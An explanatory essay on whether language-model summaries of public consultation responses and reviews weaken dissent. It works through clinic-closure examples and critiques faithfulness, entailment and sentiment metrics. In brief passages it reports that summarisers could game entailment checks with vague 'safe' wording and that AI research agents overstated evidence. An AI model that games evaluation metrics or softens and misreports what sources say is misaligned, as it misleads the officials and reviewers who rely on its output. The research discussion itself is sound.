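# Do language model summaries preserve the severity and intensity of dissent?

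## What would it mean for a summary to preserve dissent?

Language models are AI systems that produce text, and people often use them to summarise a long document, or thousands of short ones, in a page or a paragraph. Governments use them on consultation responses, the comments people send in when an authority proposes a new rule, a road or a closure. Companies and researchers use them on reviews, complaints and testimony. Much of this material is dissent, meaning an objection, complaint or accusation directed at a plan, product, institution or prevailing view. The people who write it usually hope that somebody with power will read it, but that person often reads only the summary.

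### Who summarises, and who still reads

The British government runs about 500 public consultations a year. Analysing one by hand can take months and cost up to £100,000, often in fees to outside consultants, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an official page about the AI tool Consult. Consult extracts topics from the responses and turns them into dashboards for policymakers, according to the public record *Consult*, from the science and technology department (DSIT). It was first used live in 2025, on a Scottish Government consultation, and DSIT hopes it will save officials 75,000 days of manual analysis a year (DSIT, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, 2025).

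Other government offices also use or have tested AI to analyse consultation responses. Horton (2026) reports in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that Britain's transport department holds around 55 consultations a year and can receive more than 100,000 free-text responses to one of them. Google says its Gemini models, which sort the responses, can find the themes in a few hours, with officials reviewing the results. The Government Actuary's Department's *Half a million words analysed by AI* describes a smaller job, in which staff used ChatGPT to summarise the 50 or so largest of almost 120 responses. English planning officers have piloted AI to group and summarise comments on local plans, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes a trial in which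 three New Zealand ministries used three different models. Canada used several models on its national AI consultation.

Officials relied on other people to read the public's comments long before language models were available. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation quoted in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), recalled contractors who photocopied comments on proposed US rules, cut them up and sorted the pieces into categories. US agencies still frequently hire contractors to read and summarise comments, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment. Under that arrangement somebody at least reads the comments, but a model can make that reader unnecessary.

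A summary does not always have to preserve dissent, because some readers also consult the originals. The OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) reports that when the Australian government used AI to summarise responses on regulating high-risk AI, staff still read every submission. It also lists "overly general" outputs among the risks. One interviewee quoted by Erickson (2026) uses AI only to find where comment letters discuss a subject, then reads those passages. At the other extreme, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that civil servants deciding British asylum claims read AI summaries of the interviews, and that claimants never see these summaries.

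Beth Simone Noveck, who trains public servants to run consultations with AI, argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that governments now receive more input than any person could absorb, and that "every act of compression determines what becomes visible". Some compression is unavoidable, so what matters for the people who objected is how their objections appear in the summary.

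### Ten letters about a clinic

Suppose a health board plans to close a small clinic, and ten people write in. Seven mildly approve, two object to longer journeys, and the tenth writes, "My brother died in March waiting for an ambulance. Close this clinic and you will kill people."

A summary can fail the tenth writer by omission, which means that an objection in the source has no counterpart in the summary:

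> Seven of the ten respondents supported the closure. Two objected to longer journeys.

A board member who adds seven and two will notice that somebody is missing. Nobody could notice an omission in a summary of ten thousand responses that used "most" and "some" in place of numbers.

In attenuation the objection does appear, but in a weaker form than its author gave it:

> Most respondents supported the closure. Some respondents raised concerns about access.

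The summary leaves out the death and the prediction of more deaths. It uses the same phrase for the bereaved writer and two people who dislike a longer drive, so a board member could reasonably think all three were worried only about travel.

Neutral reframing restates a harm or an accusation as a topic, a process or a request, so that nobody appears to have been hurt or blamed:

> Most respondents supported the closure. Respondents asked for engagement on the transition.

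Here even the objection has disappeared. What remains is a request, and the board can satisfy it by holding a meeting.

Attenuation and neutral reframing can be hard to separate, since "concerns about access" is already close to a topic heading. A rough test is whether the sentence still shows that someone opposes the plan. The distinctions matter because each failure needs a different check. Someone looking for objections with no counterpart in the summary will catch the omission but may well pass the other two summaries. Mahajan (2026) makes a similar point about checks for invented facts in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, where a summary can be based on its sources throughout and still "soften dissent".

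### Severity is not intensity

The tenth letter describes something terrible in forceful language. Severity is how serious the harm or fault described in a text is, and intensity is how strongly the author expresses a judgement or an emotion about it. Many texts are high in one but low in the other.

Suppose the board receives two more invented letters. One reads, "My mother died on 3 March, fifty minutes after I first rang for an ambulance. I would be grateful if the board took this into account." The other reads, "Your car park is an absolute DISGRACE. I circled it for ten minutes. Whoever runs it should be sacked!" The first letter is high in severity and low in intensity, and the second is the reverse. Removing all the anger from both would leave the first almost unchanged and the second nearly empty. An editor who kept only the most strongly worded complaints would include the complaint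 about parking and omit the death.

Certainty, or how definite a claim sounds, can also shift on its own. If a summary changes "will kill people" to "may affect patient safety", it turns the writer's prediction into a possibility and makes the harm vaguer.

Published research uses "severity" and "intensity" inconsistently. Jin and Aletras, in *Modeling the Severity of Complaints in Social Media* (2021), sort complaints into four levels: no explicit reproach, disapproval, accusation and blame. Their "severity" is the strength of the reproach, so the parking letter would probably rank above the letter about the mother. They note that these levels separate complaints by type, not intensity. *Analyzing the Intensity of Complaints on Social Media* (2022) addresses that gap with a collection of 3,103 Chinese posts, on the ground that two accusations can differ greatly in degree. The scale in *Whose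 Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, is closer to severity in the sense of harm, because it gives more weight to consequences and risk than to tone. A post moves from "mild" to "moderate" distress when, for instance, the trouble interferes with sleep, work or relationships, or when the writer mentions suicide or self-harm.

### The tools that researchers use

Anyone can check a summary of ten letters by eye. For thousands of letters, researchers use a few automatic methods, each of which detects some losses and misses others.

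An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source, while an abstractive summary is written in new words. An extractive summary of the clinic letters would either include "My brother died in March waiting for an ambulance" or leave it out, so it fails mainly by omission, although a badly chosen sentence can also make a letter look milder than it was. Abstractive summaries, which language models usually write, can fail in all three ways.

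To compare a summary with its sources, researchers often turn both into text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred of them, that a trained model assigns to a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. Each list works like an arrow in space, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For two lists a and b the formula is

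cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of the two arrows. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, which means the arrows point in nearly the same direction. (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0, which means no similarity.

Mahajan uses cosine similarity to measure coverage, or how closely something in the summary matches the content of a given response. The method compares each person's response with every sentence of the summary and keeps the highest score. A low score suggests omission, but a high score does not rule out attenuation, because cosine similarity depends heavily on subject matter. For example, "concerns about access" is milder than a letter about an ambulance that came too late, but they share a subject.

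A sentiment classifier labels a text's tone as positive, negative or neutral, sometimes with a score, and a stance classifier labels the side the writer takes. US agencies use both kinds. Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether commenters support, oppose or are neutral about a rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI to detect sentiment. Neither label carries much information about harm. A stance classifier would give the two people with longer journeys and the bereaved brother the same label, "oppose".

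Stance is also easier for models to identify than the reasons behind it. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 1,260 comments on a US rule about what food shops must stock. On a sample that people had labelled, every model averaged between 92 and 96 per cent accuracy in identifying support or opposition. When the models were asked to name each comment's main argument, the average number of different themes they produced ranged from 137 to 237. An agency could therefore get roughly the right count of opponents from any of the four models, but the account of why they were opposed could differ considerably depending on which model it chose.

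The last tool is the model judge, a language model or trained classifier that scores summaries in place of people. A researcher might give it the ten letters and a summary and ask it to rate, from one to five, how fully the summary conveys the harms described. This costs little enough to repeat thousands of times. But a judge that accepts "concerns about access" as an adequate paraphrase may give full marks to a summary that softens the harms in just this way. Some researchers pool the scores of several models. Najera and colleagues instead keep the disagreements between models and use them to identify comments that a person should read.

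### Why some loss is fair

No summary can keep everything, whoever writes it. A well-documented human example is the analysis of damage to the space shuttle Columbia, which was struck on the wing by a piece of insulating foam during launch in January 2003 and broke up on its return, killing the crew of seven. While the shuttle was still in orbit, engineers presented their analysis on slides. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that condensing such work to fit a slide inevitably loses information, and that wording and position can then misrepresent what matters most. The slides did include the crucial fact that the debris was, by one estimate, 640 times larger than anything in the data behind the engineers' model (later analysis put the figure at 400), but this appeared at the bottom of a slide with a title about "conservatism". The 40-minute briefing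 then became a three-minute item for the managers in charge.

Language models therefore shouldn't be held to a standard of full retention. Mahajan instead sets a floor, a level of coverage that a good summary should exceed. To find it for two official summaries of six sentences each, Mahajan drew six participants at random, treated their responses as the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. Even these participants' own words only partly covered what everyone else wrote, with average coverage of 0.565 on one topic and 0.579 on the other, where 1 would be a perfect match.

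A fairer standard is proportionate loss. Objections should not shrink more than approvals do, and the gravest harm in the source should still be recognisable as the gravest in the summary. The clinic letters can meet it:

> Seven of the ten respondents supported the closure and two objected to longer journeys. One, whose brother died waiting for an ambulance, wrote that the closure will kill people.

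This summary is sixteen words longer than the one that left out the death. It omits the month, the direct address to the board and whatever reasons the seven supporters gave. It also doesn't endorse the tenth letter, because "wrote that" attributes the claim to its author. The board still has to find out whether the clinic had any effect on the ambulance.

A proportionate summary has to account for severity as well as the number of people who raised a point. By numbers alone, a point raised in one letter in ten deserves a sentence and a point raised in one in ten thousand does not. But a report of a death should not become negligible because more people wrote in about something else. How much weight to give severity relative to numbers depends on a judgement about what consultations are for, which cannot be made with a similarity score.

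### Should a summary be calmer than its sources?

There are decent reasons for a summary to soften angry language. Officials have to get through the summary, and angry submissions are tiring to read and hard to compare. Some people are also angrier than others, and some anger is strategic. If the angriest letters always dominate the summary, organised groups will learn to write angry letters. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that social media platforms reward outrage over understanding, and that AI could help by condensing thousands of contributions into an overview.

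Organised pressure on consultations is real. In June 2025 Southern California's air regulator voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after a campaign had sent more than 20,000 critical comments. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the board. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders and received five replies, too few for the agency to draw a conclusion. Three of the five people who replied knew nothing about their letters. The firm behind the campaign denies having used AI for it. In Britain the health department flagged 90,835 of 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping as the work of bots. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public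 health consultation* (2026) reports that removing them turned an apparent majority against restricting disposable vapes into a four-in-five majority in favour.

Yet neither case is much of an argument for softer wording, because the problem in both was the number of responses. The British bots only ticked boxes and wrote no text, as Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) points out, so there was no tone to moderate. A calmer summary of the Californian emails would still have reported 20,000 objections. Checking identities and grouping duplicates deals with that kind of abuse, whereas toning everything down also penalises honest writers. Manufactured comments are also not the norm in public consultation. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of 42.3 million comments on US federal rules, found that the record does not fit the common belief that low-quality input swamps the process. Commenters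 addressed specific provisions and brought specialised knowledge about a third of the time.

If a summary makes dissent sound calmer, officials may misjudge how urgent the matter is. The Columbia investigators thought a senior manager could easily read the engineers' slide without realising that it concerned a threat to life. Engineers had also written e-mails that conveyed the depth of their concern, but these never reached the managers running the mission. Najera and colleagues cite earlier research in which agencies adjusted proposed rules in response to the tone of comments as well as their substance. There is also a legal risk, because a US court can strike down a rule that fails to address major concerns, and an agency is unlikely to address a concern that a summary presents as a request for engagement.

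Enríquez and colleagues want AI moderation to keep discussion civil without suppressing substantive disagreement, and a summary can make the same distinction. It can leave out the insults about the car park with little loss, as long as it still reports that the writer was furious, because fury is some indication of who will appeal, protest or stop cooperating. But it has to include the death, because a board member who reads that a man died waiting would want to see the ambulance records before voting, while one who reads only about "concerns about access" might ask for a bus timetable.

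## Why can a summary pass a faithfulness check and still weaken a complaint?

Researchers usually call a summary faithful if its source supports every claim in it. "Some respondents raised concerns about access" meets that standard for the ten clinic letters, because some respondents did raise them. The standard helps catch invented claims, but it does little to preserve the force of a complaint.

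### Reviews and the search for consensus

Much of this research used reviews of hotels, restaurants, products and films, and aimed to capture consensus. *Unsupervised Opinion Summarization as Copycat-Review Generation* (Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov, 2019) describes a system that minimizes novelty so that its summaries reflect common opinions. *OpinionDigest* (Suhara, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extracts short phrases from reviews, clusters similar ones and writes a summary from the 15 largest clusters. This is sensible for someone choosing a hotel, but unusual complaints can disappear. In one of the paper's examples, the phrases from eight hotel reviews included both "very dedicated staff" and "unkind personnel", but the summary described the staff as "very nice and helpful".

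Other systems turned each review into a list of numbers and averaged the lists. *Convex Aggregation for Opinion Summarization* (2021) reports that simple averaging makes the summaries worse. In its restaurant example, averaging produced remarks about delicious food and friendly staff that could describe almost any restaurant.

*Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett, 2022) defines a faithful summary as one that selects the most important viewpoints with the largest consensus. If five reviewers mention small rooms and eight mention dusty carpets, a summary with space for only one point should mention the carpets. The paper calls a summary "factual" if the reviews support all its claims. Under its definition of "faithful", a very short summary of the clinic letters could reasonably keep the two complaints about journeys and omit the death, unless somebody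 argued that the death was more important.

Support became a separate concern because early systems produced many unsupported claims. People who compared summaries with the original reviews found no support for 22 per cent of the sentences from Suhara and colleagues' system, and 34 per cent of those from an older system. People also go beyond their sources when they write summaries. In Amplayo and Lapata's *Unsupervised Opinion Summarization with Noising and Denoising* (2020), judges found full support for only 63.3 per cent of the sentences in human-written summaries.

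*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) describes an "opinion smoothing problem", in which a system merges detailed and varied opinions into a single sentiment. The paper credits the idea to Amplayo and Lapata, whose *Informative and Controllable Opinion Summarization* (2019) contains evidence of the effect but doesn't use the phrase. For 50 films with mixed reviews, people judged about two-thirds of the machine-written summaries positive and just over a fifth negative. When the researchers steered the more flexible of their two systems towards negative reviews, the negative share rose to only 40.7 per cent, whereas steering it towards positive reviews produced positive summaries 80 per cent of the time. For the documentary *Lost Boys of Sudan*, the review site's editor had written of a "scathing indictment of colonialism",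 but the less flexible system called the film "powerful and uplifting" even when the researchers asked for a negative summary. These findings are about tone rather than severity, and the systems are much older than today's language models.

Aghaebe and colleagues argue that large models inherit, and often amplify, the tendency to smooth over disagreement. In their experiments on film reviews, GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen-14B could represent disagreement reasonably well, but the same methods worked far less well with some other models. Their proposed solution determines the balance of opinion before a model writes the summary. It records each critic's views as pairs, such as (script, negative), and looks for the set of verdicts that disagrees least with the critics as a group. This makes disagreement harder to lose, but reducing views to pairs discards their strength. A critic who found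 the script slightly flat and one who found it racist would both be recorded as (script, negative).

### Scores that compare wording

For years, researchers mostly judged a machine's summary by comparing it with one that a person had written, known as the reference. The standard score is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest run of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The simplest version is

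ROUGE-1 recall = reference words that also appear in the summary / all words in the reference

Suppose the reference is the nine-word sentence "One respondent wrote that the closure will kill people". The summary "One respondent wrote that the closure will affect people" shares eight of those words and scores 0.89, although it leaves out the deaths. The summary "A bereaved man warned of deaths if the clinic shuts" keeps them but shares only "the" and scores 0.11.

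BERTScore uses embeddings instead of exact matches, pairing each word with the most similar word in the other text by cosine similarity and averaging the results. The sentence about the bereaved man would score better here, because "deaths" is close to "kill". But changing "kill" to "affect" still alters only one word in nine, so it may hardly change the average. When Bhaskar and colleagues used BERTScore on summaries of hotel reviews, an older system called AceSum and every system based on GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's most advanced model, scored between 88 and 90 out of 100. ROUGE separated the systems more, but its scores had almost no relationship to human ratings, with rank correlations of 0.05 for factual accuracy and −0.03 for the choice of viewpoints.

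Both scores also depend on the reference. If the reference softens a complaint to "concerns about access", a machine summary that does the same gets full marks. People may not weigh large collections of opinions well, either. Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, counted how many product reviews agreed with each statement in a summary. Human-written summaries did only slightly better than sentences picked at random from the reviews.

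### A weaker claim follows from a stronger one

A better way to check support is to test for entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first has to accept the second. Bhaskar and colleagues split each summary into simple statements and used a trained model to score every statement against every sentence in the reviews, from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for perfect entailment. They kept each statement's highest score and averaged these. The average had a rank correlation of 0.36 with human ratings of accuracy, which is modest but much better than ROUGE's.

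The check runs in one direction only, from the source to the summary. Consider the tenth clinic letter, which warned, "Close this clinic and you will kill people", and four ways to report it:

> A respondent wrote that the closure will kill people.
>
> A respondent wrote that the closure will harm people.
>
> A respondent raised safety concerns about the closure.
>
> A respondent commented on the closure.

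Each sentence follows from the one above it. If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, so the letter entails all four sentences. A perfect entailment check would pass them all.

An entailment check does catch a summary that strengthens a claim. If another letter says only, "I have safety concerns about the closure," a summary saying that the writer predicted deaths would fail, because the letter doesn't entail that. The check limits how strong a summary can be but not how weak, so the vaguest wording is the safest way to pass.

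Bhaskar and colleagues noticed this incentive and warned that a system could game their measure with "safe" statements, such as that most reviewers found the rooms clean. They therefore also measured how generic each system's summaries were. In their hotel test, AceSum had the highest average entailment score, and at least five review sentences supported 71 per cent of its statements, but its summaries were also the most generic. A measure of genericness might flag "raised concerns" if the phrase appeared in many summaries, but it wouldn't show whether the original concern was about a death or a parking space.

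A weak statement can be true and still mislead, because readers infer things from what a writer chose not to write. A board member who reads "safety concerns" will probably assume that nobody described a death, because they would expect the summary to mention one. Philosophers of language, following Paul Grice, call this kind of inference an implicature. The word "may" can mislead in the same way. If the closure will kill people, it is true that it may harm them, but "may" suggests a doubt that the letter's author never expressed. An entailment check tests only the literal content, so it doesn't detect the false impression.

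Omission passes even more easily, because the check goes through the sentences of the summary and never reaches an objection that isn't there. If somebody deleted all three objections from the clinic summary, the sentence about the seven supporters would be as well supported as before. Some scoring guides leave a little room for judgement. *HumaniBench* (2025), a set of tests for models that handle images as well as text, has judges count omissions only if they lead to implicit falsehoods or misrepresent the source. A judge could decide that leaving out the death misrepresents the letters. But under the same guide, missing a minor detail is usually acceptable, and a judge might consider one letter in ten a minor detail.

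Real checkers are less consistent than a perfect one. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes a medical report that reversed the direction of a result. FActScore, an automatic measure of how well sources support a text's claims, still gave the report a perfect score because it reused the right numbers. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested hotel descriptions and found that entailment models agreed only moderately with human judgements of faithfulness, and that language models were unreliable judges. A real checker might therefore reject "safety concerns" by accident, but not reliably.

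### Do newer benchmarks test for understatement?

Most recent scoring guides focus on claims that go beyond the source. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs its judge to accept any sentence that the source directly supports or trivially entails, and adds that "only factual content matters". *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten kinds of error in summaries of financial texts, including over-generalisation and the omission of qualifiers, but has no category for a claim that is weaker than the source. In *InFi-Check* (2026), the example of an altered prediction changes "should still reach" to "reached", which overstates the source.

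A strict judge might catch understatement using other guides. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) lists wrong verbs and adjectives as errors, and a judge could count "affect" in place of "kill" as a wrong verb. But its guide doesn't directly cover strength.

The questions used to check faithfulness can focus more on overstatement than understatement. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) breaks the judgement of a summary into 30 questions, written by a language model, in five groups of six. In the group about certainty, four questions ask only whether the summary sounds more certain than the source, for instance because it dropped "may" or "suggests". Another question is about who made a claim. Only the remaining question, which asks whether words such as "likely" and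 "possible" match the source, would also catch a summary that made a definite claim sound tentative. Six questions in the other groups also target overstatement.

The scoring dilutes that one question further. A model judge rates the summary from 1 to 10 on each question, and the method averages the ratings within each group. A summary that got 1 instead of 10 on the question about likelihood would lose only 1.5 points from its certainty score. Two questions elsewhere in the checklist, about the prominence of key points and distorted details, could catch a loss of severity if the judge interpreted them that way. The checklist does well by the field's usual standards, matching human labels of faithfulness better on average than any of the rival methods on news summaries in eight languages. A separate list by Sheth and colleagues, for judging answers against evidence, does include a question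 about both unwarranted confidence and unwarranted ambiguity.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses "smoothing" in a second sense, for conclusions that are firmer than the evidence behind them. One AI agent searches a report's cited documents for support, another searches for anything that limits or contradicts the claim, and a judge scores the claim from 1 to 5. At least 22 per cent of claims overstated the evidence enough to matter for each of the seven systems on each of four sets of questions. This kind of check can catch some lost dissent, because a summary like "Respondents supported the closure" overstates the agreement among the ten letters. But "Most supported the closure and some raised concerns" would probably score well, since it doesn't overstate anything.

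At least one recent benchmark tests for weakened claims. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that are identical except that one makes a claim models tend to accept and the other makes a conflicting claim. A summary passes if it reports the claim at full strength, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. It fails if it changes "confirmed" to "claims" or "alleges". Every model was less faithful to the claims it disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when simply asked for a summary. Zahraei and colleagues also gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation. With a simple prompt, 37 to 46 per cent of summaries were unfaithful, depending on the model, and the main fault was hedging.

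So researchers can test for understatement if they decide to. But this benchmark measures the certainty of factual claims, not the severity of a harm. The gap was near zero on political, moral and historical opinions, which are closer to most dissent. Its rule about "claims" would also need care in a consultation, because a summary should be able to attribute an unproven accusation to its author, as "wrote that" does for the clinic letter, without failing for weakening it.

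### Would checking in the other direction help?

Recall-oriented measures can catch omissions by checking whether each point in the source has a counterpart in the summary. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which covers summaries of conversations, has judges look for any turn that the summary missed. *FactSim* (2026) reduces reviews and summaries to pairs such as (price, affordable), then compares the two sets.

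These measures still don't handle severity well. *FactSim* defines a good summary as one that contains the most cited facts and leaves out less relevant ones, so it might treat a death reported by only one person as less relevant. *DIAL-SUMMER* has a category for changed meaning, which is probably its closest match to attenuation, but all the model judges it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did poorly on that category.

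Measures of coverage can even reward vagueness. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares how well summaries cover different groups of documents. Its measure treats a summary sentence as covering a document if the document entails the sentence. Any letter that entails a specific sentence also entails a vaguer version of it, which other letters may entail too. For example, "A respondent wrote that the closure will kill people" covers one of the ten clinic letters, while "A respondent objected to the closure" covers three. Replacing the first sentence with the second would triple the coverage but leave out the warning that people will die.

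Requiring entailment in both directions wouldn't work either. No summary can entail every detail of its source, so somebody has to decide which details it must keep.

Question-answering checks are one way to make that decision. A model writes questions about the source, answers them once from the source and once from the summary, and compares the answers. If the question is "Did anyone raise safety concerns?", the answer is "yes" from both the letter and a softened summary. If it is "What did the respondent say would happen if the clinic closed?", the answer from the letter is "people will die", but the softened summary contains no answer. The check can therefore detect softening if it includes the right questions, but a model that bases its questions on the most common themes may not write one about the brother. Aghaebe and colleagues raise a similar worry that when systems write summaries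 from prompted questions, the answers may mainly reflect the majority.

Even with a good question, a lenient judge may accept "patients could be affected" as a match for "people will die". The judge needs a scale that ranks death as worse than being affected in order to mark that answer down.

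## How can a loss of severity be measured?

A judge can measure a loss of severity by scoring a letter and its summary on a scale that ranks death above inconvenience, then subtracting the summary's score from the letter's. In practice, researchers usually have scores for tone rather than severity, and many compare whole collections instead of individual texts. Either shortcut can hide the loss that would matter most to an individual letter writer.

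### Five comments and two summaries

Suppose five people comment on a plan, and a careful reader scores the severity of each comment from 0 (no harm or fault) to 4 (a death or something comparable). Two systems then summarise the comments, each writing one sentence per comment, and the reader scores those sentences on the same scale.

| Comment | Source | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
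| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Summary A weakens every severe comment, while Summary B weakens none but makes two mild comments sound serious. B is clearly better at preserving severe complaints, but several common measures don't distinguish between them.

One of these is variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean:

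variance = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) uses the variance of sentiment scores to measure sentiment drift, a systematic change in emotional tone between texts and their summaries. A fall in variance shows that the scores are closer together, but not where they are on the scale. The five comments have a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 2.64. Both summaries have a variance of 0.24, although A's scores are near the bottom of the scale and B's are near the top. Variance is also easy to misread. A higher variance should mean that more emotion survived, yet the paper reports a variance of 0.208 for abstractive summaries and 0.142 for extractive ones, and still concludes that the abstractive ones lost more.

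The same paper uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the share of texts in each sentiment class before and after summarising. If P is the set of shares for the sources, Q the set for the summaries and M the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ P(k) × log₂(P(k)/M(k))

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. If 80 per cent of the sources are negative and the rest neutral, while the summaries are split evenly between the two, the divergence is about 0.07. It is the same if the sources are split evenly and 80 per cent of the summaries are negative, so the divergence doesn't distinguish softening from exaggeration.

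Divergence also doesn't depend on which summary belongs to which text. A summary C that rendered the five comments as 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4 would have the original scores in a different order. The variance would still be 2.64 and the divergence 0, even though the two gravest comments had become trivial. Krasitskii and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked whether divergence agrees with people's judgements of how well a summary preserves sentiment.

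Correlation pairs each text with its summary, so it would expose C. But it measures only whether the scores rise and fall together, not how far they move. A's correlation with the source is 0.95 and B's is 0.80, so A ranks higher even though it weakened every severe comment.

Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, ran into this problem with text generation. They asked a model for replies with a given valence, meaning how pleasant the tone is, from −1 to +1, and measured the valence of the results. The correlation between request and result was 0.94, which looks excellent. But when they asked for the most positive tone possible, the replies reached only about 0.19. They therefore report the "gain", the slope of the line that best fits the results. For summaries, the source score s would replace the request and the summary score t the result:

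gain = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²

A gain of 1 means that a one-point difference between two sources produces, on average, a one-point difference between their summaries. Kim and Khalid found a gain of only 0.26. Gain is a better measure than correlation, but it doesn't show which comments' severity changed. In the example, gains of 0.29 for A and 0.24 for B show only that both summaries flatten the differences between comments.

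The obvious remedy is to take the comments that scored 3 or 4 in the source and average the change, keeping the sign:

severe change = average of (summary score − source score), over comments with a source score of at least 3

| Measure | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance (source: 2.64) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Correlation with source | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gain | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Average change, ignoring the sign | 1.2 | 1.0 |
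| Average change, severe comments | −1.67 | 0 |
| Average change, mild comments | +0.5 | +2.5 |

A measure of lost severity has to compare each severe comment with the summary's description of it and record whether the description is weaker or stronger. Mild comments need a separate score, because otherwise a system could get a perfect score by describing every comment as extremely severe.

### Counting the texts that become calmer

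Transition rates are already paired and signed. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, used them to audit the summaries that three web browsers produce for news articles. A language model labelled the anger in each article and each summary as 0 (none), 1 (moderate) or 2 (strong), and did the same for fear. A separate classifier labelled each text as negative or not. For anger, the two rates are

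reduction rate = angry articles with a less angry summary / all angry articles

introduction rate = calm articles with an angry summary / all calm articles

A three-point scale is coarse, so a summary can lose a good deal of anger without dropping a level. The rates also depend on the labels, which are often wrong. The researchers compared the anger labels with a person's on 25 articles and their 75 summaries, and the two agreed 80 per cent of the time. The labels scored only 0.53 out of 1 on a stricter measure that gives the three levels equal weight, however common each one is.

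Classifier errors can make a system appear to suppress anger on a large scale when its summaries haven't changed the tone of any comment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are angry, the summaries preserve every comment's tone, and a classifier gets one label in ten wrong at random. It will label 180 comments angry, only 90 of them correctly. It will then label the summaries of 90 of those 180 comments calm, which gives a reduction rate of 50 per cent. Of the 820 comments it labels calm, it will label the summaries of 90 angry, which gives an introduction rate of 11 per cent.

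The raw counts show this, since 90 texts moved in each direction. McNemar's test, which Xia and colleagues applied to the negativity labels, compares those two counts. For anger and fear they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which handles scales with more than two levels. Random mistakes can't explain their result for anger, which summaries reduced in 56.1 per cent of angry articles and introduced in 2.3 per cent of calm ones. About 60 per cent of the articles contained some anger, and when anger is that common, random mistakes make the introduction rate higher than the reduction rate. But severe comments are rare in most consultations, and there random mistakes would make the loss rate much higher than the introduction rate.

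A classifier could also miss anger more often in short texts than in long ones, which would make summaries look calmer than their sources even when they weren't. Ruling this out requires checking the classifier's labels separately on summaries and sources, using more than 25 articles.

### Counting emotional words

Another approach uses a lexicon, a list of words with a score for each, instead of a classifier. The scores may measure valence (how positive a word is), arousal (how much excitement or agitation it conveys) and dominance (how much power or control it conveys). "Happy" has high valence and "sad" low, "excited" has high arousal and "bored" low, and "powerful" has high dominance and "weak" low. A program averages the scores of the words in a text. A related tool, LIWC, counts how many of a text's words belong to categories such as family or emotion, and researchers divide each count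 by the length of the text.

Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, used both on language model summaries of Americans' life stories, which the participants had told to interviewers. They calculated the relative change as

change = 2 × (summary − source) / (|summary| + |source|)

If average arousal falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the change is 2 × (−0.2) / 1.0, or −0.4. The result always lies between −2 and 2, so researchers can compare lexicons with different scales. However, the measure can mislead when values are at or near zero. If a summary contains no words from a category, the change is −2 whether the source had one such word or fifty. On a scale with positive and negative values, even a move from −0.01 to +0.01 gives the maximum score of 2.

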